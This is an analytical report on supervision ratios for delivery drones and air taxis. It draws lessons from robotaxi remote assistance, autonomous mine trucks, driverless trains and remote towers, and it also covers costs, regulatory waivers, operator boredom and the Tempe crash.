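When each supervisor oversees three aircraft and one develops a problem, its supervisor can hand the two healthy ones to a colleague and keep the troubled one, which they know best. When each oversees 20, handing over the 19 healthy aircraft would leave the colleague with 39, so it is better to hand over the troubled one. But the colleague then can't watch their own 20. Ideally, the troubled aircraft goes to a specialist who supervises no others, which is close to the arrangement that NASA's Langley Research Center favours.

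Some problems can be too urgent to hand over. If a drone has three minutes of battery left and a specialist needs two to understand the problem, the original supervisor should probably deal with it and ask a colleague to watch the other aircraft.

Sometimes the supervisor can keep every aircraft and hand a task to a colleague instead. The colleague could talk to air traffic control, for example, while the supervisor deals with a fault. The NASA experts raised this idea but didn't have time to explore it. Sharing the work this way avoids the risks of changing who is in charge, but the two people still have to agree on who is doing what.

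## Supervision ratios for robotaxis, mine trucks, trains and remote towers

Robotaxi companies assign remote workers tasks instead of vehicles. When a Waymo car needs guidance, it sends a query, and a free worker trained for that kind of query answers it. Seconds later, the same worker may be helping a different car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is one worker for every 43 cars.

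Mines, railways and airports have people who oversee several vehicles or sites from a distance. Their ratios are a poor guide for aircraft, because nearly everything on the ground can stop and wait for help. The ways they measure and limit a remote supervisor's workload are more useful.

### Robotaxi staff who advise but don't drive

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likened the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Aurora's staff can suggest what to do about an unusual road closure, but they can't steer or brake the truck. The truck follows a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

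Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar job. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones are to provide a path around an obstacle. The car usually resolves the question itself before the person replies. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

Waymo's staff don't watch the cars between questions. The company contrasted them with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor each flight throughout. Most drone supervisors also monitor continuously. Anzen's operators could oversee only six drones, largely because they had to keep scanning all of them. Waymo's staff don't have to scan, so each can cover more vehicles, but they also won't spot a problem that the car has missed.

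Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a stationary car out of a bad position at up to 10 mph. Each person handles only one car while doing this, a ratio of 1:1.

### What the Waymo ratio leaves out

The 1:43 ratio counts every car in the fleet, including parked and charging ones. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If we assume that cars on the road average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment. Counting only those cars gives a ratio of 1:23 and is closer to how uncrewed aircraft are counted in supervision ratios.

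Neither ratio shows how busy the staff are, which depends on how many questions reach a person each hour and how long each takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report on an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Waymo objected that the raw number of requests isn't very informative, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair reason not to judge a company by its total requests, but it doesn't apply to the number that a person answered.

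The missing number will matter more as the fleet grows. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 people on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the human work per car by 85%. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen and expects them to keep falling.

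Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, published more. In 2023 it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) quotes its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough utilisation, the share of time each assistant was busy:

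| Cars per assistant | Help needed 2% of the time | Help needed 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% |

Most of this range is below the usual 70% limit. The true figures were probably lower. Vogt said, in a comment that Teslarati reproduced, that the cars resolved many requests before anyone looked at them, so some of the "assisted" time may have involved no human work. However, the averages don't show busy periods. Cruise's cars started a session every four or five miles, so at an assumed 10 mph, 20 cars would start 40 to 50 sessions an hour, and several would often overlap.

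### When the answer is late or wrong

If a Waymo car loses contact with the remote staff, it should keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks should pull off the freeway if nobody responds. To prevent a backlog, Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or make fewer cars available to passengers.

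Pulling over is usually safe, but it made a crash in San Francisco worse in October 2023. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian, and its software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car then began to pull over, dragging the person underneath it. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote staff saw that evening. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew the company's driverless permit later that month. A remote assistant can't be relied on to prevent this kind of harm, because the car acts within seconds and the assistant first has to understand the scene.

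Stopped cars can also block a street, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut.

Remote workers can also give wrong answers. All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cited an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show a weakness in the safeguard. The software can reject bad advice only if it can detect that the advice is bad, and the car requested help because its software was uncertain.

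Markey's office also worried about transmission delays. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines, where about half the staff work. The office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When staff advise a vehicle rather than drive it, the extra tenth of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person needs to look at the scene and reply, during which the scene can change, for example if a school bus puts out its stop sign.

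Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is weak evidence about the staffing ratio because the crash rate mostly measures the software, which brakes and swerves by itself. Late answers from remote staff would show up in how long cars block traffic or keep passengers waiting.

### Road rules on remote staff

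California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes rules adopted in April 2026. The rules set training standards for remote staff and require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. The summary mentions no ratio of remote staff to cars. The time limits are easier to check than a ratio would be, but a company could meet the 30-second limit for emergency workers while its own cars waited much longer for answers.

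According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the California DMV first proposed permits for remote drivers and remote assistants, but the final rule requires them only for drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definitions of the two roles to match an industry standard after companies complained.

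The line between the roles is disputed. Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car asking for help could count as partly automated for a few tens of seconds, with a human sharing responsibility for the driving, before becoming fully driverless again. Waymo says its software remains in control throughout. The school bus case gives Koopman's argument some support. If a car passes a bus because a person misread the scene, that person has done part of the driver's job, even without touching the controls.

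Other rules and proposals do fix a ratio. A California bill, SB 1246, proposed at least one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles at all times, and these workers would have to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 people on duty, more than eight times the roughly 70 remote assistance agents Waymo had in February 2026. They would help in a sudden surge of requests, but most would have little to do on a normal day. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed this, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

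Germany and the UK regulate the role instead. German law has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. The supervisor can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and can switch it off. If the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on driverless journeys.

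### Haul trucks on closed sites

Driverless trucks have carried ore in mines since 2008. They work in an easier environment than robotaxis, because the mine operator controls who enters and which roads each truck may use. Crewed vehicles on site transmit their positions to the trucks' control system. A controller, sometimes in a city hundreds of miles away, updates the map, assigns work and deals with trucks that have stopped. A truck stops when it detects an obstacle or loses its radio link, and workers in the pit carry emergency buttons that can halt the trucks around them.

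Counting trucks per controller leaves out the people in the pit who drive to a stopped truck and check what is in front of it. Suppose a controller has 20 trucks, each of which stops once every two hours. Each stop takes three minutes of the controller's time, and half of the stops also need a 12-minute visit. The controller is busy half the time, but the visits take up all of a second person's time. With these invented figures, counting both people changes the ratio from 1:20 to 1:10.

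Vehicles can still collide on a closed site. In August 2014 a driverless truck and a crewed water cart collided at a junction in a Western Australian mine. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late. A controller would have had only seconds to notice the conflict and act, so having more controllers probably wouldn't have prevented the collision. Protection against such collisions has to come from the traffic rules and the truck's own sensors.

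### Trains that signalling keeps apart

On a fully driverless metro, a few controllers can run a whole line because the signalling system keeps the trains apart. It sets a point that each train may not pass, and moves that point forward only when the track ahead is clear. If a train gets too close to that point or loses the signal, it brakes. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most other hazards off the track. The controllers deal with delays, faulty doors and passengers who need help.

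This protection works only while the system controls every train. In May 2021, a train carrying 213 people on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line collided in a tunnel with an empty train that a worker was driving by hand after a fault. Many of those on board the first train were injured. The danger arose when a person took over from the automation, which is also when a remote supervisor's attention matters most.

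Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system applies the same principle to iron ore trains about a mile and a half long in Western Australia. The trains began running without drivers in 2018, and controllers oversee them from Perth, roughly 900 miles away. Signalling keeps the trains apart, and cameras cover the level crossings, where the public can get onto the track. A loaded train needs a long distance to stop, so a controller who sees a car on a crossing may be able to do little about it. In May 2024 a driverless train ran into a set of stationary wagons, which hurt nobody but showed that the network can't guarantee separation in every case.

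### One controller for several airports

Remote airport towers are closer to drone supervision, since the traffic is in the air. Cameras at the airport send pictures to a controller elsewhere, who gives pilots clearances by radio. Sweden opened the first such service in 2015, with controllers in Sundsvall handling traffic at Örnsköldsvik. Each controller handled one airport at a time. In a 2016 trial, a single controller in Dublin handled Cork and Shannon together, and the Irish Aviation Authority concluded that this was as safe as using the local towers. The authority both regulated and ran the country's air traffic control, so it was assessing its own service. European researchers later tried three airports per controller in simulators.

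The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance allows one controller to serve several airports at once but doesn't treat any one number of airports as safe everywhere. The air traffic service provider has to show that the controller can handle the combined traffic, including when something goes wrong at one of the airports. Providers can keep the workload manageable by spreading out arrivals, limiting traffic or passing an airport to another controller. The controller must also be able to tell the airports apart, since a clearance for the wrong runway could cause a collision.

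Similar conditions would suit a drone centre, but losing contact with a drone supervisor is more dangerous than losing contact with a tower controller. Each aircraft near a remote tower has a pilot who can circle, follow the published radio-failure procedures or use reserve fuel to fly to another airport, while a drone can only carry out its programmed response.

### Stopping and landing

The time a vehicle can safely wait changes how many of them one person can cover. In the M/M/1 queueing model, the chance that a call waits longer than a given time is:

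chance of a late answer = utilisation × exp(−(1 − utilisation) × time available ÷ time per call)

If each call takes one minute on average, the results are:

| Time the vehicle can wait | Late answers, supervisor busy 40% of the time | Late answers, supervisor busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 12% | 38% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 30 minutes | almost none | 0.01% |

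A supervisor who is busy 70% of the time would almost never be too late to help a robotaxi that can wait at the kerb for half an hour. The same supervisor would be late for about one call in six from drones that must have help within five minutes. Reducing that to about one call in 900 would require a supervisor who is busy only 10% of the time, and who could therefore cover a seventh as many vehicles if each one called as often. A drone that can land safely without help doesn't face this limit, but it needs a suitable landing place within reach throughout the flight, whereas a car usually has a kerb nearby.

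The measurements used in these industries apply to drones better than the ratios do. A drone company could record how many calls per flight hour reach a person, how long each takes and how long the slowest answers take. The slowest answers matter more than the average, because the average can be two seconds even when one drone waited ten minutes. The company should leave out requests that the aircraft resolved alone, or report them separately, since mixing them with requests that reached a person made Cruise's figures hard to interpret.

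Zoox cuts back service when its staff are busy. This would also work for drones, but only if the drone company cuts back while its staff can still land the drones already in the air.

The main lesson from rail is to automate separation rather than leave it to the supervisor. Route-planning software can keep a company's own drones apart, but it can't keep them away from a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position. Such a helicopter is outside the system, much as the manually driven train was in Kuala Lumpur. Until drones can reliably detect these aircraft themselves, someone has to watch for them.

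## The ratios companies use and what they save

Delivery companies have approvals for as many as 100 drones per supervisor, but some of these don't cover paid delivery, and some require other people to watch the sky. Each drone added per supervisor saves less than the one before. Going from one drone per supervisor to 20 cuts the cost of supervision by 95%, and going from 20 to 100 saves only another 4% of the original cost.

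### What the approvals allow

Wing has several approvals with different limits. In Australia, Wing (2024) announced that one pilot could oversee up to 50 drones in the air, more than three times its earlier limit. Warwick reported the same figure in *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. This approval covers an ordinary service that delivers restaurant food to homes in Melbourne.

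Wing's highest US limits come from waivers, which exempt a company from particular FAA rules. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for May to August 2025 allowed 50 drones per pilot, but only in areas closed to anyone not taking part. The drones also had to stop at set points until someone confirmed by sight that they were in position. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for September 2025 to 2029 raised the limit to 100, but requires observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone. Drones flying beyond the pilot's sight can't carry other people's goods for payment.

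Counting observers can greatly reduce the number of drones per person. The area in the Oregon State and Wing simulator study measured 37 by 20 miles, or 740 square miles. If each observer could watch a circle two miles in radius, covering that area would take at least 59 observers. With the pilot, that makes at least 60 people for 100 drones, or fewer than two drones per person. A small test site might need only one or two observers.

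Paid delivery needs separate approval. The FAA (2024), in a notice about certifying Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone, said the company planned to have each pilot oversee up to 20 drones. Scheff and colleagues later gave Wing's ratio as 1:16.

Zipline's limits differ even more, but they apply to different operations. In slides for a UN aviation agency event in May 2026, Zipline (2026) listed a ratio of 1:100 among the main approvals behind its US delivery service. This figure is Zipline's own account of its approval. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, which excludes paid delivery, allows up to ten drones per pilot at two named sites. The pilot must be on location, and flights must stop if an outside aircraft enters the area.

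Other companies started with far fewer drones per pilot. Australian Aviation reported in May 2022 that Swoop Aero had approval for five drones per pilot and hoped to reach 30. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) describes UPS's plan to move its drone pilots to a centre in Kentucky, starting with one drone each.

| Company and use | Ratio | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swoop Aero, deliveries in Australia | 1:5 | May 2022 | Approved, with 1:30 hoped for | Australian Aviation |
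| Asylon, security patrols | 1:6 | 2023 | Tested in flight | Ljungren |
| UPS, US deliveries | 1:1 | September 2023 | Starting ratio under an exemption | FAA |
| Wing, US deliveries | 1:20 | January 2024 | Planned maximum | FAA |
| Wing, Australian deliveries | 1:50 | July 2024 | Approved | Wing |
| Wing, simulated deliveries | 1:76 on average | August 2024 | Simulated, with a target of 80 to 100 | Adams and colleagues |
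| Wing, closed US sites | 1:50 | May 2025 | Approved until August 2025 | FAA |
| Wing, US flights with observers | 1:100 | September 2025 | Approved, but not for paid delivery beyond sight | FAA |
| Zipline, two US sites | 1:10 | November 2025 | Approved, but not for paid delivery | FAA |
| Zipline, US deliveries | 1:100 | May 2026 | Approved, according to the company | Zipline |
| KDDI, drones in four parts of Japan | 1:10 | 2026 | Demonstrated | Washinmura |

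Air taxi developers work with lower numbers, such as the three aircraft per supervisor in Wisk's simulation with NASA.

According to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch as BVLOS Rules Near Finish Line*, published in April 2026, a company with a waiver might manage a handful of flights at once, while the proposed Part 108 rule could allow 100 or 200. That may be true of most companies, but seven months earlier Wing already had a waiver for 100. The new rule may therefore matter most to smaller companies and to paid delivery. None of these documents gives the average number of drones a supervisor actually oversees.

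### The cost per flight hour

The cost of supervision depends on how many aircraft are really flying, and on how many people the company pays to keep one desk staffed:

supervision cost per flight hour = hourly cost of one person × people paid per desk ÷ (ratio × share in flight)

Here the ratio is the number of aircraft assigned to each supervisor, and the share in flight is the average fraction of those aircraft in the air. "People paid per desk" is 1 if the company employs only the supervisor, and more than 1 if it also pays relief and reserve staff.

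Suppose each person costs $100 an hour, and each supervisor oversees 20 drones, half of which are flying at any time. If the company pays three people for every two desks, the labor cost per flight hour is 100 × 1.5 ÷ (20 × 0.5), or $15. That cost would be $5 if all 20 drones were always flying and the company paid only one person per desk.

| Ratio | Always flying, no extra staff | Saving from the row above | Half flying, 1.5 people per desk |
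|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $100 | | $300 |
| 1:5 | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| 1:20 | $5 | $15 | $15 |
| 1:50 | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| 1:100 | $1 | $1 | $3 |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the number of aircraft per supervisor, because each later increase divides a cost that is already smaller. McGrogan and Schneider's estimates for the Predator followed the same pattern.

A company saves less if it flies fewer drones than the ratio allows. At $100 an hour, supervision in the Wing simulator would have cost $1.32 per flight hour with the average of 76 drones in the air, compared with 50 cents with the permitted 200. Reserve staff can raise the cost more. In the earlier example where half of 60 drones needed a person to land them, paying the three supervisors and five reserves would cost about $13 per flight hour, although the nominal ratio would still be 1:20.

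An hourly cost of $100 probably overstates what most drone pilots cost a company. James McDanolds, who runs a drone training school, is quoted by AIN as putting pay at roughly $50,000 to $68,000 a year. Over 2,080 working hours, that is $24 to $33 an hour before benefits, training and office costs. If the full cost is $50 an hour, every figure in the table halves, and going from 1:20 to 1:100 saves only $2 per flight hour.

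The person supervising 100 drones may need to be more skilled, though. McDanolds once worked at Flirtey, a delivery company in Nevada with a waiver for up to ten drones at night, and said the team there had to think like air traffic controllers. Higher pay is affordable at such ratios, because doubling the pay of a supervisor with 100 drones adds $1 per flight hour, the same as hiring a second supervisor to share them.

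### Parcels and air taxis

A parcel drone needs a higher ratio than an air taxi because each flight earns so little. Suppose a drone earns $5 for a ten-minute round trip, or $30 per flight hour. An air taxi that carries three passengers for 15 minutes at $50 each earns $600 per flight hour. These prices are invented, but the gap in hourly earnings is large enough that the exact figures don't matter much.

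| Ratio | Supervision as a share of parcel income | Supervision as a share of air taxi income |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 333% | 17% |
| 1:3 | 111% | 6% |
| 1:20 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1:100 | 3% | 0.2% |

At 1:1, the parcel company spends more than three times its income on supervisors. It needs a ratio of 1:20 to bring supervision down to 17% of income, the same share as for an air taxi at 1:1. The table uses a cost of $100 an hour for both supervisors. If an air taxi supervisor costs twice as much, the air taxi needs a ratio of 1:2 to keep the share at 17%.

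An air taxi company can also gain from removing the pilot, even if each supervisor oversees only one aircraft. If this frees a seat that the company can sell, the company earns another $200 per flight hour, twice the cost of a full-time supervisor on the ground. Going from 1:1 to 1:3 saves a further $67 per flight hour. This is less than the extra seat earns, so an air taxi company depends less on a high ratio than a parcel company does.

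### How much traffic a high ratio needs

A high ratio saves money only if enough aircraft are in the air to fill it. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA publishes draft environmental assessment on DFW drone delivery, invites comments*, Wing planned up to 25 launch sites in the Dallas-Fort Worth area, each with up to 400 deliveries a day. If each delivery takes ten minutes and the service runs for 12 hours, the average number of drones in the air is:

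25 sites × 400 deliveries × 1/6 hour ÷ 12 hours = 139

Supervisors cost the following at $100 an hour each, before relief and reserve staff:

| Ratio | Supervisors on duty | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 139 | $16.68 |
| 1:5 | 28 | $3.36 |
| 1:20 | 7 | $0.84 |
| 1:50 | 3 | $0.36 |
| 1:100 | 2 | $0.24 |

Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 drones per supervisor saves one supervisor in a service that covers a large metropolitan area, or 12 cents per delivery. The actual gain is smaller because one supervisor can't cover all 139 drones while the other takes a break, so the company needs a third person for relief. Adding a relief supervisor increases the staff by half at 1:100, but by only a seventh at 1:20.

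More drones also fly during the dinner rush than on average. If the number doubles, the company needs 14 supervisors at 1:20 but only three at 1:100. A high limit can be valuable during busy hours because the company would otherwise have to refuse orders or employ people who have little to do for the rest of the day. However, a storm or a network failure would also affect the most drones during those hours.

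A single site with 400 deliveries a day has fewer than six drones in the air on average, so a company with one such site would gain almost nothing from a 1:100 ratio. Zipline's figures suggest that few companies have enough traffic to give one supervisor 100 aircraft. Its slides list totals of 130 million miles and 2.3 million deliveries, and a rate of about 3,000 deliveries a day. The totals work out to about 57 miles per delivery. At an assumed 60 mph, Zipline would have about 118 aircraft in the air at an average moment, spread across several countries. The true number is probably lower because its newer aircraft make shorter trips. Two supervisors at 1:100 could in theory cover all of them, but time zones, languages and national rules would make that impractical.

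### Ground staff and maintenance

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who spoke to Aerospace America about NASA's display research, called remote supervision "key to increasing flights and controlling pilot costs". It does control pilot costs, but many of the people in a drone operation aren't pilots.

UPS's exemption shows that moving pilots to a remote centre can increase the number of staff. In an example the company gave the FAA, one route had a pilot and two observers. The pilot also did jobs at the launch site, so after the move the route would need four people, three on site and the remote pilot.

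UPS then wanted to replace the observers with ground radar. Workers would still have to inspect the drones before flight, and UPS expected to start with two of these ground workers per pilot on some routes. With one drone per pilot, that is three people per drone. If the pilot could oversee 100 drones but each still needed two ground workers, the total would be 2.01 people per drone, about a third fewer. To save more, the company would need ground workers who could each serve several drones.

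Asylon's tests had the same problem, with up to eight people for six drones. If each person cost $100 an hour, supervision and site staff together would cost up to $133 per flight hour, compared with $100 for one pilot per drone and no helpers.

Maintenance doesn't get cheaper when each supervisor oversees more drones either. McDanolds told AIN that technicians are scarcer than pilots. Technicians with basic skills start at about $60,000 to $70,000 a year, and the most skilled can earn up to $90,000. The FAA has no qualification for them comparable to the one for aircraft mechanics, so companies have to judge competence themselves.

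The waivers also limit pilot sharing after repairs. Under Zipline's waiver and the shorter of Wing's two waivers, a repaired drone needs a test flight under the standard rules for small drones, which require one pilot for each aircraft. If every drone needed a 15-minute test flight after every 20 flight hours, and the pilot cost $100 an hour, testing would add $1.25 to each flight hour, compared with $1 for supervision at 1:100. Technicians with a pilot's certificate are in demand partly because they can do these flights themselves.

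### Whether the ratio decides if the business works

The Dallas plan provides a rough test of how much the ratio matters. The figures below are invented, except for the 400 deliveries a day at a busy site. They leave out insurance, software, customer service and drone development.

| Cost per flight hour | Busy site, 400 deliveries a day | Quiet site, 40 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| One ground worker at $30 an hour, for 12 hours | $5.40 | $54 |
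| Rent of $3,000 a month | $1.50 | $15 |
| A $10,000 drone that lasts 2,000 flight hours | $5 | $5 |
| Maintenance | $5 | $5 |
| Total before supervision | $16.90 | $79 |

With six deliveries per flight hour, adding supervision gives:

| Ratio | Cost per delivery, busy site | Cost per delivery, quiet site |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $19.48 | $29.83 |
| 1:5 | $6.15 | $16.50 |
| 1:20 | $3.65 | $14.00 |
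| 1:100 | $2.98 | $13.33 |

If customers pay $5 per delivery, the busy site breaks even at a ratio of about 1:8. It loses money at 1:5 and makes money at 1:20. The quiet site loses money at every ratio because its ground worker and rented space cost the same whether or not anyone orders.

The ratio can determine whether a delivery business is profitable, but mainly between 1:1 and about 1:20. Beyond that, the number of orders matters more. Going from 1:20 to 1:100 saves 67 cents per delivery, which the company could also gain by charging 67 cents more. A business that is profitable at 1:100 but not at 1:20 has so little margin that a small rise in rent or repair costs would also make it unprofitable.

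Moving supervisors to a remote centre can reduce staffing even if each one watches only one aircraft, because the centre pools quiet sites. Ross Pontes, a flight operations manager at Zipline, argued in the company's account of its control centre that Zipline couldn't station operators in hundreds or thousands of small buildings. If 100 sites each have one drone that flies half the time, staffing every site takes 100 pilots. A remote centre would have about 50 drones in the air on average, so even at 1:1 it would need only about 50 pilots, plus some spare for busy moments.

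Large companies still have a reason to want 1:100. In the Dallas example, going from seven supervisors to two saves $6,000 a day in one metropolitan area, or about $2.2 million a year and nearly $11 million over five years. If the higher ratio caused one extra accident in those five years and the accident cost the company $10 million, the company would still come out slightly ahead. It would therefore have no financial reason to go back to 1:20, even if the accident had killed someone.

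## When supervision is real and when it exists only on paper

A company can name a supervisor for every flight even if that person has no real chance of preventing an accident. To prevent one, the supervisor must be paying attention when the problem occurs and must also have information about it, time to act, a command that works, and the authority to use it.

### How a high ratio weakens oversight

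Suppose a fault makes a delivery drone drift towards a radio mast. Someone who oversees only that drone can follow it on a map, look through its camera and order it to climb.

A supervisor of 50 drones has less information about one that drifts, because it is one marker among many and its details may appear only when the supervisor selects it. FleetScape's pilots already knew much less about each drone's condition with ten drones than with five.

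The number of drones per supervisor doesn't change the time available to respond to a hazard, but tasks for other drones can use up that time. If a drone will hit a mast in 60 seconds and the supervisor needs 35 seconds to notice, understand and respond, the supervisor has 25 seconds to spare. A supervisor who first has to finish a 30-second task for another drone will be too late.

Commands tend to become less precise as one supervisor oversees more aircraft. One click can pause take-offs for a whole fleet, but it won't stop a drone already in the air from hitting a mast. An order to climb may also fail if the fault is in the software that carries it out.

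Supervisors may also feel less free to use their authority when stopping their drones would delay 50 customers instead of one. They may wait for more evidence or ask a manager first. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study already found early intervention hard to justify.

A supervisor who divided attention evenly among 50 drones would have 1.2 seconds per minute for each. In practice, the supervisor has to rely on alerts to identify which drone needs attention, and a drone whose own position reading is wrong may not trigger one.

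### Boredom and distraction

Aerospace America (2026) reported a talk in which Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, called human operators "poor monitors." She cited a 1951 National Research Council report on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Even pilots on board can lose track, as a Northwest Airlines crew did in 2009 when they overshot their destination by 150 miles.

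*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) tested what happens when people supervise several uncrewed vehicles with very little to do. Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 produced complete data. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, in a mission to find, track and destroy targets. The software planned the vehicles' work and prompted people to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Only four targets appeared in the session. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access, while a camera recorded where their attention went.

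| What participants were doing | Average time in four hours | Average share | Range between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending only to the mission | 82 minutes | 34% | 10% to 75% |
| Watching it while doing something else | 53 minutes | 22% | 9% to 55% |
| Not paying attention to it | 106 minutes | 44% | 7% to 79% |

The mission required less than five minutes of work in four hours, not counting monitoring. Participants kept busy for about 27 minutes, regardless of how often the software prompted them. Hart concluded that people with too little to do create work for themselves. The participants' focused attention still declined over the four hours.

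*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports what appears to be the same experiment and shows that distraction didn't always ruin performance. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% below the best, because they kept switching back to the mission. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Participants generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the session went on, even as their attention declined. A supervisor can therefore answer prompts quickly while becoming less likely to notice a problem that the system doesn't prompt them about.

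Regular switching worked partly because the simulated vehicles were slow, taking almost an hour to cross the map. A drone emergency may allow much less time. Suppose a supervisor looks away from a drone for ten minutes and, at a random moment in that time, it develops a fault that triggers no alarm and leaves four minutes to act. The supervisor will check back soon enough only if the fault begins in the last four minutes, so 60% of such faults will be noticed too late.

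The experiment didn't vary the number of vehicles, so it can't show whether a higher ratio makes boredom worse. More drones might relieve boredom by giving the supervisor more to do, though each drone would get less attention. The conditions also differed from a real control room. Distractions were freely available, but participants were competing for a $250 prize, which probably made them more attentive.

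In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013), each participant completed one four-hour session with attention alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were often distracted, but perhaps not those who could stay focused without them.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was driving itself along a lit road at 9:58 pm with an operator in the driver's seat. The woman was walking her bicycle across the road, away from a crosswalk.

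The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. The software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

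The operator was looking down towards a phone near the bottom of the centre console. Police had earlier concluded that the operator was watching a television show. The drive had lasted only about 19 minutes, so attention can lapse long before the end of a shift.

This operator had almost everything a supervisor needs. The operator could see the road through the windscreen, the brakes and steering worked, and using them was the operator's job. Someone already watching the road could probably have braked in time. A remote supervisor with many drones couldn't watch each one like that and would depend on alerts. In Tempe, an alert would have come too late because the software didn't recognise the danger.

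The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their overreliance on the automation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Taking the blame without having control

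A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and, by extension, the company behind it.

When a company assigns 50 drones to one supervisor, it chooses the ratio, the display and the alert thresholds. If a drone crashes, the records show who was on duty and which alert that person missed. With hindsight the alert looks obvious, even if it was one of 26 in that hour. The company can then replace the supervisor and keep the ratio that caused the problem.

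Pritchett pointed out that under US FAA rules, a pilot in command, even a remote one, can delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for the flight. A supervisor could therefore be responsible for a manoeuvre that the software chose and completed before anyone noticed it.

The Tempe crash is only a partial example of supervision on paper, because the operator could have watched the road and braked. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert in a car that mostly drove itself, and attention predictably lapses in such a job. It is fair to put the main blame on the design of the job if most trained people would have failed in the same position.

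### Relying on tested automation instead

Some people in the industry draw a different conclusion from the evidence on boredom. They argue that if people can't watch for rare failures hour after hour, safety should depend on tested automation instead, and the supervisor should handle service problems and exceptions without having to watch every flight.

Automation doesn't get bored, and it can react faster than a person, as it did in Anzen's flight tests. A company can also test software in millions of simulated flights and correct a fault in every drone at once, whereas retraining one supervisor does nothing for the others. Supervisors who don't have to watch every drone have more time for the weather, blocked landing sites and drones that request help. Driverless metros already work in a similar way.

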